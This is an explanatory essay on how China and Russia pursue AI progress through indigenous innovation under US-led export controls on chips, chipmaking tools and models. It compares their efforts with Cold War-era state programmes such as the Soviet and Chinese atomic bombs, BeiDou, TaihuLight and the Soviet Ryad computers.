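# Indigenous innovation as a route to AI progress for China and Russia under technology restrictions

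## What is indigenous innovation, and what are China and Russia denied?

Indigenous innovation means building up a country's own ability to design, make and improve a technology, including by absorbing and reworking technology from abroad. The phrase translates the Chinese *zizhu chuangxin*, which China's government adopted as a national goal in 2006. It describes much of what China and Russia are now attempting in artificial intelligence (AI), though Russia uses another name for it. The United States and its allies refuse to sell either country the best of the chips and machines that advanced AI depends on, and both governments fund programmes to replace them. The United States and its allies similarly limited technology exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994, through a committee called CoCom.

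### The Chinese definition

China began a 15-year science plan in January 2006. *China's 15-year science and technology plan* (Cao, Suttmeier and Simon, 2006) identifies its two large ambitions, which were to make China an "innovation-oriented society" by 2020 and a world leader in science and technology by 2050. The plan itself, the State Council's *The National Medium- and Long-Term Program for Science and Technology Development (2006-2020)*, defines indigenous innovation as original innovation, integrated innovation, and the "re-innovation" of imported technology after Chinese engineers have assimilated it.

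Original innovation produces something without a close predecessor. One candidate is LightGen, an all-optical chip that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University presented in December 2025. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites reports that it generates images faster, and with less energy, than some of Nvidia's AI processors. Integrated innovation combines existing parts into a new product. An example is Huawei's Ascend 910C AI chip, which consists of two earlier 910B chips in one package, according to MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*. The Yi language models of the Chinese startup 01.AI are an example of re-innovation, because they use the architecture of models that Meta had published.

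Because it includes the third form, the Chinese idea of indigenous innovation does not require doing everything alone. The State Council credited two decades of technology imports with raising the level of Chinese industry. But it warned that a country that imports technology without absorbing it weakens its own research and falls further behind, and that in critical areas "core technologies cannot be purchased". It published that sentence thirteen years before the United States blacklisted Huawei, so restrictions may have sped up China's drive but did not start it.

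The Chinese original of the State Council's plan, *国家中长期科学和技术发展规划纲要 （2006━2020年）*, sets targets for 2020 that include research spending of at least 2.5% of GDP and dependence on foreign technology below 30%. Two of its sixteen "major special projects" concern chips. One covers high-end processors and basic software, and the other covers the manufacture of very large integrated circuits.

Later documents kept the goal and, for some time, the openness to foreign sources. The CPC Central Committee and State Council's *Outline of the National Innovation-Driven Development Strategy* (2016) still treated foreign talent and technology transfer as crucial. The tone had changed by April 2025, when, according to MERICS, Xi Jinping called for "self-reliance and self-strengthening" and for "independent and controllable" hardware and software at a Politburo session on AI.

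### Three things it is not

Import substitution replaces a foreign product with a domestic one, whether or not the domestic one is new or as good. Furnaces from the Chinese toolmaker Naura are an example. According to CSIS, they reportedly make up 60% of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces on one production line at SMIC, China's most advanced contract chipmaker. The line makes a generation of chips that is well over a decade old, and foreign firms had long sold furnaces for making them.

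Copying reproduces someone else's design. In a secure laboratory in Shenzhen, for example, former engineers from the Dutch firm ASML reportedly built a prototype of the most advanced kind of chip-printing machine, which only ASML sells. They used parts from older ASML machines bought second-hand.

Self-sufficiency is the condition of needing nothing from abroad, however a country reaches it. In 2024 China's industry ministry reportedly told telecom operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. An operator can comply by installing any Chinese chip that works, even if it is worse than the foreign chip it replaces.

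Most AI developers write for CUDA, the software through which programmers use Nvidia's chips. The Chinese chip designer Moore Threads offers a layer that lets CUDA programs run on its own chips, but it must revise that layer whenever Nvidia changes CUDA. Huawei instead wrote its own system, CANN, for its AI chips. MERICS found that CANN was far less mature than CUDA, that the chips crashed often, and that developers were reluctant to switch. Indigenous innovation can therefore produce a worse product, at least for some years, but Huawei can change its design without waiting for Nvidia.

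These categories overlap. A team that copies a machine may learn enough to improve it, making the copy the first step of re-innovation. Whether that happens depends on absorptive capacity, the ability of firms and institutes to understand, use, spread and improve what they obtain from elsewhere. Cheung (2010), in *The Chinese Defense Economy's Long March from Imitation to Innovation*, described China's arms industry as partway along this path, helped in part by foreign know-how. The industry aimed to catch up by 2020, and Cheung expected radical breakthroughs five to ten years after that.

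### Russia's "technological sovereignty"

Russia's government officially defined technological sovereignty in May 2023, in a policy paper on technological development to 2030. Anichkin (2026) quotes the definition in full in *The Legal Framework for Ensuring the Technological Sovereignty of the Russian Federation*. In summary, Russia is to have critical and widely used technologies under national control, its own lines of development, and the means to manufacture from them, so that the state and society can pursue their own goals. This definition emphasizes possession and control, whereas the Chinese one emphasizes ability.

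Anichkin traces the term to a presidential decree of October 2019, which called for a necessary level of independence in AI, partly through a preference for domestic products. In other fields, the policy at the time was import substitution, such as a planned move to Russian office software from 2016. In June 2022, four months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Vladimir Putin told an economic forum in St Petersburg that import substitution was no panacea, and that a country that only replaces foreign goods with copies, however good, risks always having to catch up.

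Officials then tried to make the goal concrete. Dmitry Peskov, the president's representative for digital development, proposed a "Diamond Fund" of thirty to fifty home-grown technologies, according to FPRI's *Understanding Russia's Efforts at Technological Sovereignty* (2022). The government instead set a target of cutting a "coefficient of technological dependence" 2.5-fold, according to PortNews' *Concept of Russia's technological development by 2030 to be approved* (2023). A law of December 2024, in force since June 2025, provides for state budget funding of technology projects and for the country to keep control of the results. Anichkin also counts joint work with friendly states as a means to technological sovereignty, so the Russian goal does not exclude foreign help either.

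### The layers of AI

MERICS divides AI technology into a "stack" of chips, software frameworks, and models with their applications. It helps to treat the machines that make the chips as a separate bottom layer and applications as a separate top layer.

Chipmaking machines print, etch, coat and heat a silicon disc repeatedly until it holds finished circuits. In the printing step, called lithography, a machine projects the circuit pattern onto the silicon with either deep ultraviolet (DUV) light or extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose shorter wavelength allows finer patterns. Engineers label each generation of manufacturing by its process node, such as 28 nm or 7 nm, where a smaller number means denser and more efficient chips. A factory that reaches a node also needs a high yield, the share of manufactured chips that work, because a low yield means fewer good chips and makes each one more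 expensive.

AI chips, the second layer, are processors for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. A company such as Nvidia or Huawei designs the circuits with specialised software, much of it Western, and a factory with the right machines makes the chips. Each processor also needs enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside it that supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. This layer provides compute, the total processing power available for AI, which is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the performance of each. The United States and China control about 90% of the compute behind the most advanced systems, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), so Russia is among the countries that share the remaining 10% or so.

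Software frameworks are toolkits for designing and training models. The two leading ones, PyTorch and TensorFlow, are American in origin and free for anyone to use. They run only on chips they support, so Huawei writes extensions to make them run on its own chips. Building a model requires a framework, data, skilled people and, above all, enough compute for training. Applications, such as a chatbot or a factory inspection system, need a model and enough compute to run it for every user.

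A shortage of chipmaking machines therefore means fewer chips, and so less training. Developers can make up part of the loss. Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, found a way to train one model on a mixture of foreign and domestic chips, and Chinese manufacturers link larger numbers of weaker chips into one system, though this uses more electricity. Governments can also block some layers more easily than others. A lithography machine has to be physically shipped across a border, whereas a framework can be downloaded under a permissive licence, which MERICS considers it unlikely that Washington could stop. The same applies to open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run.

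### The restrictions since 2019

The current series of restrictions began with one company, Huawei, which the US Commerce Department put on its Entity List in 2019. Exporters may not sell controlled goods to foreign organisations on this list without a licence. The department then applied the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to goods that foreign factories make with American technology. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of Huawei's AI chips, had to stop making them. Within the chip layer, this affected manufacturing. Huawei could still design chips, and by 2022 it had reworked its 910 chip into the 910B for production at SMIC.

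The measures against Russia after February 2022 were much broader. The United States, Canada, Australia, the EU countries and some Asian states broke off scientific and technical cooperation and banned exports of critical goods, while many foreign companies left. Anichkin cites a count of 2,754 sanctions before the invasion and 15,821 more in the two years after it. Many of these name individuals, so the totals are a poor measure of restrictions on technology. Russia lost its normal supply of machines, chips, and commercial software and support, but free frameworks and open-weight models remained available.

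In October 2022 the United States extended its restrictions from one Chinese company to the whole country. The new controls covered the two lowest layers, advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, the Commerce Department added more types of machine a year later and extended the licence requirement for them to 21 other countries under US arms embargoes. CSIS judges that the equipment controls have in effect held Chinese chipmaking at 7 nm in the near term. The United States has since loosened the chip controls a little by approving sales of Nvidia's H200, the company's second most powerful AI chip at the time.

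The United States extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024. Until then, a Chinese company could make its own processor and import the memory for it. Huawei reportedly bought a large stock of HBM from South Korea before the controls took effect, according to MERICS.

The United States next moved to restrict access to AI models. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule covering chips and "closed-weight" models, those whose parameters the developer keeps secret (JD Supra, 2025). That May, days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would not enforce the rule. On 12 June 2026 it directed Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere, access to its Mythos and Fable models (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*,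 2026). Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models, meaning the most capable ones.

The June directive changed little for China itself, since Beijing had already banned the leading Western chatbots. It matters more as a precedent. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that any country relying on another's models now has to consider that it could lose access to them within days.

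The latest measure on the chip layer restricts remote use of chips rather than ownership. A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's chips could rent time on them in, for example, a Malaysian data centre. Part of this route was already closed. In guidance of 31 May 2026, the Commerce Department's export-control office, BIS (2026), pointed out that chips for a firm with its headquarters in China need a licence wherever the firm installs them, but this did not cover renting from another company's data centre. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, under a rule in force since 19 November 2026, advanced chips need a licence if they go into data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries. These countries include Russia, and the operators must identify their end users,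 Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. Sales of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now generally need licences as well, because buyers there might pass them on.

### Three ways to measure a lead

How much these restrictions deny China and Russia depends on how one measures a technology lead. The first measure is time, the number of years since the leader was where the follower is now. The second is performance, usually the ratio between each side's best products. The third is quantity, the number of units each side can make or obtain.

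The speed of progress links time and performance. If the leader's performance doubles every *d* years and its best product is *R* times as good as the follower's, then the lag is *d* × log₂*R*. A fourfold gap is two doublings, so the follower is two years behind if performance doubles every year and six years behind if it doubles every three years. Quantity has no such link to time or performance, because it depends on factories, yield and money.

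How far Huawei's 910B chip trails Nvidia's chips depends on whether one compares release dates, performance or sales. MERICS estimates that on paper the 910B performs about as well as Nvidia's A100. The 910B dates from 2022 and the A100 from 2020 (MERICS gives 2019), so the lag is two or three years. The performance gap is large when the 910B is compared with the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022. In 2024 Huawei sold about 200,000 AI chips, while in China alone Nvidia sold more than a million H20s, a model it had weakened to comply with the export rules.

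Sales are also an imperfect measure of capacity. CSIS cites a projection that domestic suppliers will hold half of China's AI chip market in 2026, but Beijing has been pressing companies to avoid American chips, and domestic suppliers' share can rise because American competitors have left the market. Compute, which combines the number of chips with their performance, is the relevant measure for training the largest models. A country that needs only a few thousand chips for a weapons programme can be much closer to the leader than its total compute suggests.

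## When have state programmes built advanced technology under an embargo?

People usually cite four cases as evidence that a determined government can build what other countries refuse to sell it. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949. China tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and hydrogen bombs in 1966 and 1967, and launched a satellite in 1970. Its BeiDou navigation satellites have provided global coverage since 2020, and its Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer, built with Chinese processors, became the world's fastest in June 2016. All these programmes reached their goals, but the nuclear programmes and BeiDou used foreign technology at important stages, and none of the four had to produce millions of units.

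### The Soviet atomic bomb

During the Second World War the United States hid its bomb project from the Soviet Union, then its ally. It also restricted sales of uranium, but allowed the sale of about 300 kilograms in 1943 because a refusal might have revealed its own interest. That year the Soviet government set up a small nuclear laboratory in Moscow under the physicist Igor Kurchatov. Work stayed slow until the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, according to *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000). A decree of 20 August 1945 then created a committee and a directorate to build the bomb, under Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

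The Soviet Union copied the American design for a plutonium bomb. According to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, reported on American bomb materials and designs in September 1945, and a month later Beria received a detailed plan of the plutonium bomb. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa argued for an independent design, but the government preferred one that had already worked.

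Uranium was harder to steal than information. In May 1945 Kurchatov's laboratory had seven tons of uranium oxide. The first Soviet reactor needed 46 tons of uranium, and the reactor that made plutonium for the bomb needed 150. Soviet mines could not yet supply enough. Search teams followed the Red Army into Germany and brought back about 300 tons of uranium compounds, including more than 100 tons that two physicists found at a tannery in Neustadt. Soviet scientists had been prospecting for radioactive minerals since early in the century, and Mellor (2021), in *Soviet uranium boosters*, regards this work as the basis of the whole project.

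Kurchatov thought the German uranium had saved the Soviet bomb project a year. Oleynikov estimates that German materials, equipment and scientists together saved up to five years. That larger figure is doubtful for the 1949 test, because the first Soviet bomb used plutonium and much of the German scientists' work was on enriching uranium, which means raising its share of the explosive isotope.

The cost of the project is uncertain. Smith's *Costing Nuclear Programs* reports that even the CIA had to estimate foreign nuclear spending indirectly, partly by analogy.

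### China's bombs and first satellite

China decided to build a nuclear bomb in January 1955, and at first it relied on the Soviet Union. By the end of 1959 Moscow had sent 233 experts and helped train some 260 Chinese. In 1957 it also promised a sample bomb with technical documents. Relations worsened after China shelled an island held by Taiwan in 1958 without consulting Moscow. In June 1959 the Soviet leadership withheld the sample, and by late August 1960 all its nuclear specialists had gone home. Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, found that only nine of the thirty nuclear projects Moscow had promised to support were complete in September 1960. Nine others had to close for lack of Soviet equipment and materials.

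China nevertheless tested a 22-kiloton bomb on 16 October 1964, a little over five years after the Soviet refusal. Its leaders had expected it to take eight. Historians disagree about how much the earlier Soviet aid contributed. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* argues that China did not depend on it, partly because the Soviet side never handed over some of the designs it had promised. Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the aid agreements. Their case is stronger, because an incomplete delivery can still include a working reactor, trained engineers and a half-built enrichment plant. A Soviet diplomat in Beijing later called the refusal a blunder, saying it had come too late to stop the project and had left Moscow without leverage.

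From 1962 a committee led by Premier Zhou Enlai supervised the work. Its other members were seven vice-premiers and seven ministers. Marshal Nie Rongzhen managed the programme.

The hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to set off a much larger fusion reaction, owed less to foreign help. According to Zhang (2024), in *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb*, physicists got special permission to borrow every issue of the *New York Times* and *Pravda* since 1945 and read them for clues. They found one sentence, which credited the American physicist Edward Teller with a brilliant idea but did not explain it. One of them noticed that nuclear missiles in magazine photographs were long cylinders, while his colleagues were studying a spherical design. China tested the principle successfully in December 1966, two years and two months after its first atomic bomb, which was faster than any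 of the other four nuclear powers. Zhang writes that China did this without foreign help, which is mostly right, although the designers began with a Soviet model and Soviet experts had helped design the plant for one of the fuels.

Estimates of the cost of China's nuclear programme differ widely. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* gives 10.7 billion yuan in 1957 prices. A magazine of a Chinese state-owned arms company put it at 2.8 billion yuan, according to a news article that guanyu9 (2014) reposted in *The day China entered nuclear age*. In *What Has Their Bomb Cost the Chinese?*, Barnett (1966) estimated $2.5 billion up to the first test by pricing the necessary facilities at American costs. Other estimates at the time ranged from about $250 million to $6.8 billion.

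Barnett, an American army engineer, also calculated that for roughly the same money China could have bought 38 fertiliser plants, enough to meet the lowest estimate of its farmers' needs. The bomb programme continued through the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, when many of its staff were starving.

The satellite grew out of the missile programme, which had also begun with Soviet equipment and training. China approved the satellite project in 1965 and launched Dong Fang Hong 1 in April 1970 on a rocket derived from its own missiles. The satellite weighed 173 kilograms, about twice as much as Sputnik, which the Soviet Union had launched in 1957.

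### BeiDou

The embargo on satellite navigation was much looser. Anyone in China could use the American Global Positioning System (GPS) for free, but the American military controlled it. In 2003 China joined Galileo, Europe's rival project, despite American objections to sharing technology with military uses, according to eoPortal. By June 2006 European governments had largely agreed to keep China off the body that would own the system and oversee its encrypted government signal, SpaceNews reported.

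A navigation satellite broadcasts the time, and a receiver works out its position from the delays of several signals, so its accuracy depends largely on the satellites' atomic clocks. In 2006 China was buying 18 to 20 rubidium clocks from a Swiss company, with the Swiss government's approval. These clocks were about three times less accurate than the rubidium clocks on Galileo. The European Space Agency owned a better type, the hydrogen maser, which the company could not export without the agency's consent. The company's chief executive expected China to match the company's rubidium clocks within three or four years.

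*The Research, Development, and Acquisition Process for the Beidou Navigation Satellite Programs* (Pollpeter, Besha and Krolikowski, 2014) found that BeiDou's satellites were then using Chinese atomic clocks, with Swiss ones as backup. CGTN's *Atomic clock on China's BeiDou-3 lose only a second every 300 million* (2020) reports that Chinese rubidium clocks had fully replaced imports since 2012. Xinhua's *China's self-developed BDS officially opens for global users with upgraded services* says this was true of only some of the satellites, which fits better with the 2014 finding. Chinese state media also disagree about the clocks' accuracy. CGTN reports that they lose a second every 300 million years, but the system's chief designer told Xinhua in 2017 that they lose one every 3 million years (*Better rubidium clocks increase BeiDou satnav accuracy*).

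China's military was the main customer for BeiDou, and a state-owned space company built the satellites. Expanding the system to global coverage cost about $8 billion, similar to what other countries spend. Pollpeter and colleagues saw little or no advantage from starting late. In 2014 BeiDou was accurate to 10 metres, compared with 7.6 metres for GPS satellites first launched in 1989 and 3 metres for the newest ones.

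### Sunway TaihuLight

In 2015 the United States refused to let Intel supply processors for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, a Chinese machine that was then the fastest in the world. Fourteen months later another Chinese computer, TaihuLight, took first place in the TOP500 ranking using only Chinese processors. TaihuLight was probably not a response to the refusal, though commentators often present it as one. Its developer, a national research centre for parallel computing, was already using an earlier chip of the same family in a supercomputer in 2011, according to TOP500's *China tops supercomputer rankings with new 93 petaflop machine*. China responded to the refusal with an accelerator chip for Tianhe-2. The upgraded machine entered the ranking in 2018 and still used Intel processors alongside the new chips.

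TaihuLight reportedly cost 1.8 billion yuan, or about $270 million. It achieved 93 petaflops, or 93 million billion calculations per second, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2016). That was almost three times the speed of Tianhe-2. TOP500 ranks computers using a test called Linpack, in which they solve a huge set of equations. Linpack uses the processors heavily and the memory lightly, which suited TaihuLight.

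A second test, HPCG, depends much more on moving data in and out of memory, as many scientific programs do. TaihuLight ranked third in the results published that June (HPCG, 2016).

| Computer | Linpack (petaflops) | HPCG (petaflops) | HPCG as share of theoretical peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunway TaihuLight (China) | 93.0 | 0.37 | 0.3% |
| Tianhe-2 (China) | 33.9 | 0.58 | 1.1% |
| K computer (Japan) | 10.5 | 0.55 | 4.9% |

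The K computer was five years old and had a ninth of TaihuLight's Linpack score, but it was about 50% faster on HPCG because TaihuLight's memory is slow. According to Rupp (2016), a quarter of a TaihuLight processor can do 765 billion calculations per second but receives only 34 billion bytes in that time, or one byte for every 22 calculations. A number in such programs normally takes up eight bytes, so the processor has to do about 180 calculations with each number it fetches to avoid waiting. The design saved power, and The Next Platform's *A Look Inside China's Chart-Topping New Supercomputer* describes the slow memory as the tradeoff. AI chips face the same problem, so they need high-bandwidth memory.

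Better software could not remove this limit. *Performance Optimization of the HPCG Benchmark on the Sunway TaihuLight Supercomputer* describes a later rewrite of the HPCG code that used 77% of the machine's theoretical memory bandwidth, leaving little more to gain. As this work also illustrates, ordinary users must substantially rewrite programs written for Intel chips to make them run well, because most of the processor's cores have a small local memory that programmers must manage themselves.

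It is unclear how much scientists used TaihuLight. Teams using it won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award for supercomputing applications, in 2016 and 2017, for simulations of the atmosphere and of an earthquake. This shows that experts could put the whole machine to serious use, but prize-winning runs are poor evidence of how busy it was in a normal week. An American machine overtook it in June 2018, and it was still 24th in the ranking almost ten years after its debut, according to Lafayette, in *National Supercomputing Centre and Sunway TaihuLight*.

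### How the programmes worked

The time from decision to first result varied less than the lag behind the leading country.

| Programme | Start | First working result | Years taken | Lag behind the first country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 4 years |
| Chinese atomic bomb | 1955 | 1964 | almost 10 | 19 years |
| Chinese hydrogen bomb | 1960 | 1966 | 6 | 14 years |
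| Chinese satellite | 1965 | 1970 | 5 | 13 years |
| BeiDou | 1994 | 2000 (China), 2020 (global) | 6 and 26 | 25 years for global service |
| TaihuLight | before 2011 | 2016 | more than 5 | none on Linpack |

In each case the state was the main customer, and often the only one, so it could set a clear requirement and keep paying until someone met it. China's hydrogen bomb programme, for example, had one buyer and no cheaper competitor. In 1965 its designers worked to a target code-named "1100", which stood for a 1,000-kilogram warhead with the force of 100 *wan* tons of TNT, or one megaton (a *wan* is 10,000).

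The nuclear programmes also had priority for scarce people and materials. A Chinese guideline of July 1958 required all other projects to take second place. In the Soviet Union, Beria's organisation competed with the construction ministry for mills and got them for its uranium mines. Despite its priority, the Chinese programme lost potential recruits to the political campaign of 1957, when officials branded 30% of Peking University's physics graduates "rightists" and sent them to the countryside.

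BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system, initially lacked such priority. In the 1980s and 1990s, some Chinese leaders saw no point in paying to replace GPS, which was free, and human spaceflight came first in the space budget. BeiDou's developers could build prototypes only after officials took money from other programmes. Progress sped up in the 2000s, when the government had more money and saw dependence on GPS as a danger.

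The programmes also commonly tried several technical routes at once. Soviet scientists worked on three ways to enrich uranium, as well as on plutonium, which avoided the need for enrichment. Fifteen organisations submitted designs for one component, a membrane with microscopic pores. The winning design performed poorly, so two groups of German scientists developed alternatives, and the Soviet Union put both into production. China started its hydrogen bomb research in 1960 at a separate institute, to avoid distracting the people working on the atomic bomb. The two teams merged in 1965, after each had explored ideas that turned out to be dead ends.

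This approach wastes a lot of money, and the governments accepted that. The first Soviet enrichment plant opened in 1948 with 6,200 machines and at first produced nothing. Even after workers replaced almost 5,000 leaking compressors, the plant could enrich uranium to only 75%. The bomb required 90%, so engineers had to finish the enrichment with a different method. A plant in Norilsk for heavy water, which some reactors need, never worked reliably, and the authorities closed it in 1962. A private company would probably have gone bankrupt, but the Soviet state could tolerate such failures because other routes to the bomb were succeeding.

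### The programmes that failed

Nuclear weapons programmes offer a better test of what causes success than a list of famous successes, because researchers have counted the failures too. Features shared by famous successes may also have been present in programmes that failed. Every dedicated bomb project that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began between 1970 and the early 2010s, only three succeeded, and those took about seventeen years.

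The political scientist Jacques Hymans attributes the difference mainly to management, arguing that programmes do well when leaders leave technical decisions to the scientists, as Nie Rongzhen did in China. A review of his book *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2013) lists Iraq, Yugoslavia and Argentina among the failures. His explanation is plausible, but supplier countries also tightened their controls on nuclear exports during the 1970s, which could explain part of the slowdown. The averages alone cannot separate the two causes.

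Some Chinese programmes were less successful. The navy ran the project to launch missiles from submarines, and could not shield it from the Cultural Revolution as the army shielded the bomb. The submarine missile project ran into far more trouble, although the same government wanted both. Lewis (2014), in *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, told a US congressional commission that many countries had tried and failed to build advanced arms. He considered China the only developing country that showed signs of succeeding, after decades of heavy spending, foreign investment and espionage. Even China was still struggling to build a modern jet engine. The Soviet Union fell behind in civilian computing despite generous state funding. Concentrated state effort therefore makes success more likely but does not guarantee it.

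Engineers in the successful programmes also had the advantage of knowing that their goal was achievable. After Hiroshima, the Soviets knew that an atomic bomb would work, and China's physicists knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible, though they had to work out the principle themselves. Such knowledge keeps a government from giving up too early, but it can also steer engineers towards an inferior method. Soviet scientists had favoured centrifuges for enriching uranium until intelligence reports revealed that the Americans were using gaseous diffusion, in which uranium gas passes through thousands of porous membranes. They switched to diffusion, then revived the centrifuge after the war and built full-scale centrifuge plants in the 1960s.

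### From a few units to millions

A nuclear deterrent needs only a few working weapons. Decades after its first test, China had about 20 intercontinental missiles, while the United States had almost 600, according to the National Security Archive. The plan for China's BeiDou navigation system called for 35 satellites, and by 2016 one institute could make up to 50 satellite clocks a year, enough for the whole system. At these quantities, a factory can test every unit by hand, discard most and still meet its target.

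TaihuLight came closest to mass production, with 40,960 processors, but these were a single order for one machine. Huawei sold about five times as many AI chips in 2024, still far fewer than Nvidia sold in China. A low yield is a much bigger handicap at such volumes than it is for satellite clocks.

Copying also works less well when products improve every year. A Soviet copy of a 1945 bomb was still a formidable weapon in 1949, but a copy of a four-year-old chip is much less useful because the leader has since made better ones. If performance doubles every two years, a copying project that took as long as the Soviet bomb would end with a product that had a quarter of the performance of the leader's newest, and one that took as long as China's first bomb would end with about a thirtieth. A follower can avoid this only by aiming for a future product, which means giving up the advantage of a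 design it knows will work.

The four programmes are therefore good evidence that a state can obtain a small number of machines that are very hard to make. China's project to build an EUV lithography machine, which insiders have compared to the Manhattan Project, is a similar task, at least until the first machine works. The programmes are much weaker evidence that a state can supply an AI industry, which needs the machines to print chips cheaply every day and needs better chips the following year.

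China succeeded in building the BeiDou satellites as a state project for the military, but by early 2014 its receivers were failing in the consumer market. A basic Chinese receiver cost several times as much as a comparable GPS unit, and more than 95% of the navigation devices in China used GPS chips. In 2012 BeiDou had 120,000 users, 15% of its capacity. Chinese companies responded by using government subsidies and buying foreign technology, including an American maker of high-precision receivers. Foreign chipmakers began adding BeiDou to their GPS products, so customers could use the Chinese satellites without buying a Chinese chip.

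## Why did Soviet computing fall behind despite heavy state funding?

The Soviet Union designed some excellent computers, but it never learned to make reliable ones in large numbers or to improve them as quickly as American companies did. By the mid-1980s it was three to more than ten years behind the United States, depending on the type of equipment. The Western embargo probably contributed to this gap, but the planned economy seems to have done more damage, because Soviet industry made poor use even of technology it could obtain legally.

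### The first Soviet computers

Soviet engineers began work on their first computer in Kyiv in the late 1940s. In 1952 a team under Sergei Lebedev at a Moscow institute completed the BESM, then the fastest computer in Europe. The institute's later BESM-6 entered production in 1968 and performed about a million operations per second. Both were Soviet designs, but the state built only one BESM and, over 19 years, 355 BESM-6s.

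Ordinary users had much worse machines. The Minsk-32, perhaps the most common computer for data processing, performed about 25,000 operations per second and ran for an average of 20 hours before failing, according to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973). Comparable American machines ran for several hundred hours. Soviet factories made about 1,300 digital computers in 1972, while American factories made more than 20,000. Most Soviet models could not run each other's programs, so users had to write much of their own software, which was of little use to anyone else.

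### The decision to copy IBM

In 1964 IBM introduced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. Soviet planners wanted a similar family for managing the economy. In 1966 Lebedev's institute, which initially led the project, issued a report that commented favourably on IBM's series, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum.

Accounts of when the government decided to copy IBM differ by about five years. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, recalled that a senior Soviet official had revealed such a plan about ten years earlier. Cappiello's University of Maryland thesis emphasises a 1967 resolution that made imports of foreign computers part of a plan to boost Soviet production. The official history gives December 1969, when the Soviet Union and five East European countries agreed to develop the computers together,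 in a series they called Ryad.

Copying IBM's design promised to save time, because it already worked, and to give Soviet users access to a huge library of IBM programs. Some Soviet scientists wanted to develop a domestic design such as the BESM instead, and some found copying degrading. The CIA thought the idea of copying was sound.

Soviet computing did not fall behind for lack of money. In 1967 a member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences put the cost of the Ryad computer programme at 10 billion rubles, or $13.8 billion at the official exchange rate, which overvalued the ruble. IBM's programme had cost about $5 billion. Soviet sources reported that 300,000 people were working on Ryad across the bloc, compared with 172,000 in the entire American computer industry.

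The government planned to start series production in 1970 and apparently hoped to make 3,000 to 5,000 computers a year by 1975. In 1973 the CIA found the programme at least three years late and expected only a few hundred machines in 1975. One mid-sized model, the ES-1030, cost 900,000 rubles, about five times the price of its IBM counterpart at the official exchange rate. It also cost nearly three times as much as a Minsk-32, so the Minsk factory kept making the older machine.

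### Why the copies were late

Soviet engineers knew how IBM's computers worked but could not make the same parts. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) describes how they tried to copy a family of Texas Instruments chips, ran into production problems, and had to add a transistor to the circuits. IBM's circuits were of a different kind and ran at different speeds. IBM's microcode, the lowest-level instructions that control the hardware, was therefore practically useless on the Soviet circuits, so each of the first Ryad models needed new microcode.

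The operating systems were easier to reuse, and IBM had put much of the information about them in the public domain. Even so, Western experts judged that the Soviet bloc took about as long to adapt this software as IBM had taken to write it. Young programmers found the work tedious, and few had experience testing large systems.

Soviet engineers also adopted some Western ideas that had not worked well. The ES-1050, one of the largest models, had twelve-layer circuit boards, while American designers typically used no more than four layers on similar boards. The CIA suspected that Soviet engineers had read the many Western articles praising multilayer boards but missed that enthusiasm later faded as American manufacturers discovered how many boards came out defective.

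A shortage of chips also held back Soviet computing. The chip industry was centred on Zelenograd, a new town near Moscow that the government made a microelectronics hub in the 1960s. Making 3,000 of the simplest Ryad computers a year would have taken 50 to 60 million chips, but the country made only 30 to 40 million in 1972, and weapons makers also wanted the best of them.

Low output also made Soviet chips worse. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) reports that companies in the non-communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and that Soviet output was probably a hundred to a thousand times smaller. American manufacturers credited much of their improvement in yield to high volume, because a company that makes millions of chips soon learns which steps ruin them.

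### The gap in the 1980s

The CIA's 1985 estimates compare the dates on which each country first delivered equivalent civilian products.

| Technology | American lead |
|---|---|
| Semiconductor memory | 3 to 5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4 to 6 years |
| Magnetic disk storage | about 10 years |
| Supercomputers | at least 9 years (1976, against 1985 at the earliest) |

These figures understate the Soviet lag, because a first delivery may be a single poor machine. The CIA thought that accounting for volume and quality would add at least several years to the lag. The following year, it estimated that the Soviet semiconductor industry was eight to nine years behind, according to Merton's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*. A 1983 American intelligence estimate, in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, put Soviet military technology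 only about five years behind and found that the gap had narrowed.

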